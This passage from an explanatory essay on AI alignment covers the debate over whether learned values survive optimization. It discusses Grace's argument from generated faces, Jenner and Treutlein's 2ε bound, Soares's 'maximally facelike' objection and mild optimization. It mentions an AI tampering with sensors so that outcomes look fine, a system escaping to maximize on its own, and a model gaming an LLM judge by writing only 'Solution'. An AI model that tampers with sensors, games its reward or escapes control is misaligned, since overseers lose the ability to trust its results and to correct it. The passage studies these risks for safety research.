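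Neither version reports an experiment. Both recommend starting with inputs so small that every possible one can be listed, such as 5-by-5-pixel black-and-white images, of which there are about 34 million.

CEDA, which trains networks on random noise, is probably the closest thing to a test, because average confidence on random images is a rough substitute for V. CEDA minimized that average, but on most datasets a search still found noise that the network labeled with near certainty. So a region that seems small when measured by random sampling can still be easy for an optimizer to reach. Shrinking class regions may also reduce accuracy, since Fort and colleagues found that better networks usually have larger ones.

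### The debate about generated faces

The examples of smileys and burritos suggest that a learned concept will probably miss something important. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, questioned this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She was responding in part to Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that values everything people care about except avoiding boredom. It might create a future in which one excellent moment repeats forever.

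Grace objected that this example removes a whole component of human values, whereas a system that learns from many examples is more likely to get each component slightly wrong. Human faces are also fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, because a face without a nose looks terrible, but image generators don't leave out noses. Nearly all the faces on a website of generated portraits looked normal, and the one exception Grace remembered was made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but deep learning doesn't leave out components in this way.

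On this view, the important questions are how far the learned values are from human ones and how far is too far. Some distance must be tolerable, because people's values also differ from one another's. Grace said the distance could be too large if training examples are limited or if the system only pretends to have the intended values during training.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that small errors can be harmless if they are small everywhere. Let U be the true value of each state of the world and U′ the learned version, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If s* is the best state according to U and s′ is the best according to U′, then

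U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε.

An optimizer that uses U′ therefore loses at most 2ε. If values range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02.

The guarantee disappears if U′ is badly wrong in even one state. Suppose there are a trillion states and U′ is exact in all of them except one worthless state, to which it gives the highest score. The average error is negligible, but the optimizer picks that state. Training reduces the average error on the examples, but the optimizer's choice depends on the largest overestimate it can find. Jenner and Treutlein expect such overestimates, such as a high score for a world in which an AI has tampered with the sensors so that everything looks fine to people.

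Nate Soares of MIRI objected similarly to the faces, writing, "Wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human." A generator produces typical faces, but an AI with a goal would look for the highest score.

Some commenters on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, thought the demand was confused. One pointed out that a generator turns random numbers into faces, and that setting those numbers to zero, their most probable value, gives an ordinary face. Others replied that the most probable face was the wrong test. Someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, so the score has to remain reliable when they search for the essay that maximizes it. The most probable essay, according to one commenter, would be a single word repeated to the end.

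Defenders of the analogy answered that good generators don't just maximize a score. A diffusion model, which gradually turns noise into an image, learns what images are like, and a classifier can then steer it toward faces. An AI could plan the same way, using a model of human values to steer a model of plausible futures. The critics agreed that staying close to typical images prevents nightmarish results, but argued that it does so by accepting a lower score. One predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce good faces only with great difficulty, if at all. A defender acknowledged that when diffusion models are used for planning, giving more weight to the score produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

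Soares's objection fits the evidence on classifiers well. Images that ordinary networks give near-maximal scores are usually unrecognizable, and improving the networks' accuracy has not reliably fixed this. Adversarially trained networks are a partial exception.

None of this refutes Grace's claim about learning. As one commenter noted, Grace's point was that learned models don't leave out a key feature of a face, which can be true even if classifiers are easy to attack. Image generators are good evidence for that point, but much weaker evidence that optimizing a learned score would be safe.

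### Typical plans and exceptional ones

The importance of the distinction between sampling and maximizing depends on how exceptional a plan has to be. Suppose an AI draws n plans from a model of typical human plans and carries out the one with the highest score. It can pick a disastrous plan only if the n plans include one. If each plan has a probability p of being disastrous, the probability of that is at most n × p, however wrong the score is.

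If each sampled plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of being disastrous, choosing the best of 1,000 plans leads to disaster at most one time in a million. But among a trillion plans, about 1,000 would be disastrous, and if a faulty score ranks those highest, the AI will almost certainly choose one. Sampling protects people as long as they are satisfied with the best of a modest number of typical plans.

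This is close to what Taylor and colleagues call mild optimization, in which a system stops once it has achieved its goal fairly well. Jenner and Treutlein doubt that it would be enough for the hardest tasks. A face generator imitates existing faces, but there are no examples of superhuman performance to imitate. They also expect people to want AI for problems humanity can't currently solve, such as preventing all diseases, and any solution to those would have to be unusual.

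The calculation also depends on disastrous plans being rare among the samples, and they might not be if the model of typical plans is poor in unfamiliar situations.

### Knowing a concept and having it as a goal

A system can have an accurate concept of human values without pursuing those values. Several people in the 2022 debate said this had been the main worry all along. They expected an advanced AI to understand well what people want, and they thought the difficulty was making it care.

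Others thought this misrepresented the history. In 2008, Yudkowsky had said the real problem was communication, because no set of training examples could fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". If examples now convey such categories much better than he expected, that is good news about one part of the problem. A critic replied that timing is crucial, since an AI may come to understand goodness only after people can no longer change its goals.

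The judges that Zhao and colleagues tested show that a model's score may not reflect its knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B accepted most empty responses to arithmetic problems, but none when it didn't see the question. It could evidently tell that a blank isn't an answer, but the verdict used as the reward often didn't reflect this. The training optimized one particular output of the judge, and that output was less reliable than the judge's abilities would suggest. This explanation doesn't require the judge to have had goals of its own.

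Labels can correct such an output in the cases they cover, as they did when Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge on empty openings. Jenner and Treutlein argue that even predicting exactly which of two outcomes people would say they prefer would not be enough, because an AI optimizing that prediction would favor outcomes that look good over those that are good. They want a way to direct an AI toward its best understanding of what people want instead of a stand-in picked out by training. Progress in generating faces provides little evidence about how to do that.

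Grace returned to the subject in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*, a Hear This Idea interview recorded after the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in large AI experiments. Grace still found it promising that AI learns subtle, messy things from examples, and compared such AI to a genie that has watched someone make many good trips to a café and then arranges another one. Grace was unsure why the maximally face-like image mattered, since people would presumably use an output that looks right over one that looks wrong.

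One of the hosts suggested that this works only while people are choosing, and that a system powerful enough to escape and maximize on its own would be different. Grace agreed that such a system would be concerning. Grace also recalled a rough estimate of a 19% chance that AI destroys the world, and thought the figure might have gone up since.

People can lose control over which outputs are chosen even if a model never escapes. In reinforcement learning, a program compares outputs by their scores and adjusts the model long before anyone reads them. Zhao and colleagues' model learned to write only "Solution" in this way. They could easily recognize the failure because the answers had become absurdly short, but a response that raised the score while still looking like a careful answer would have been much harder to notice.
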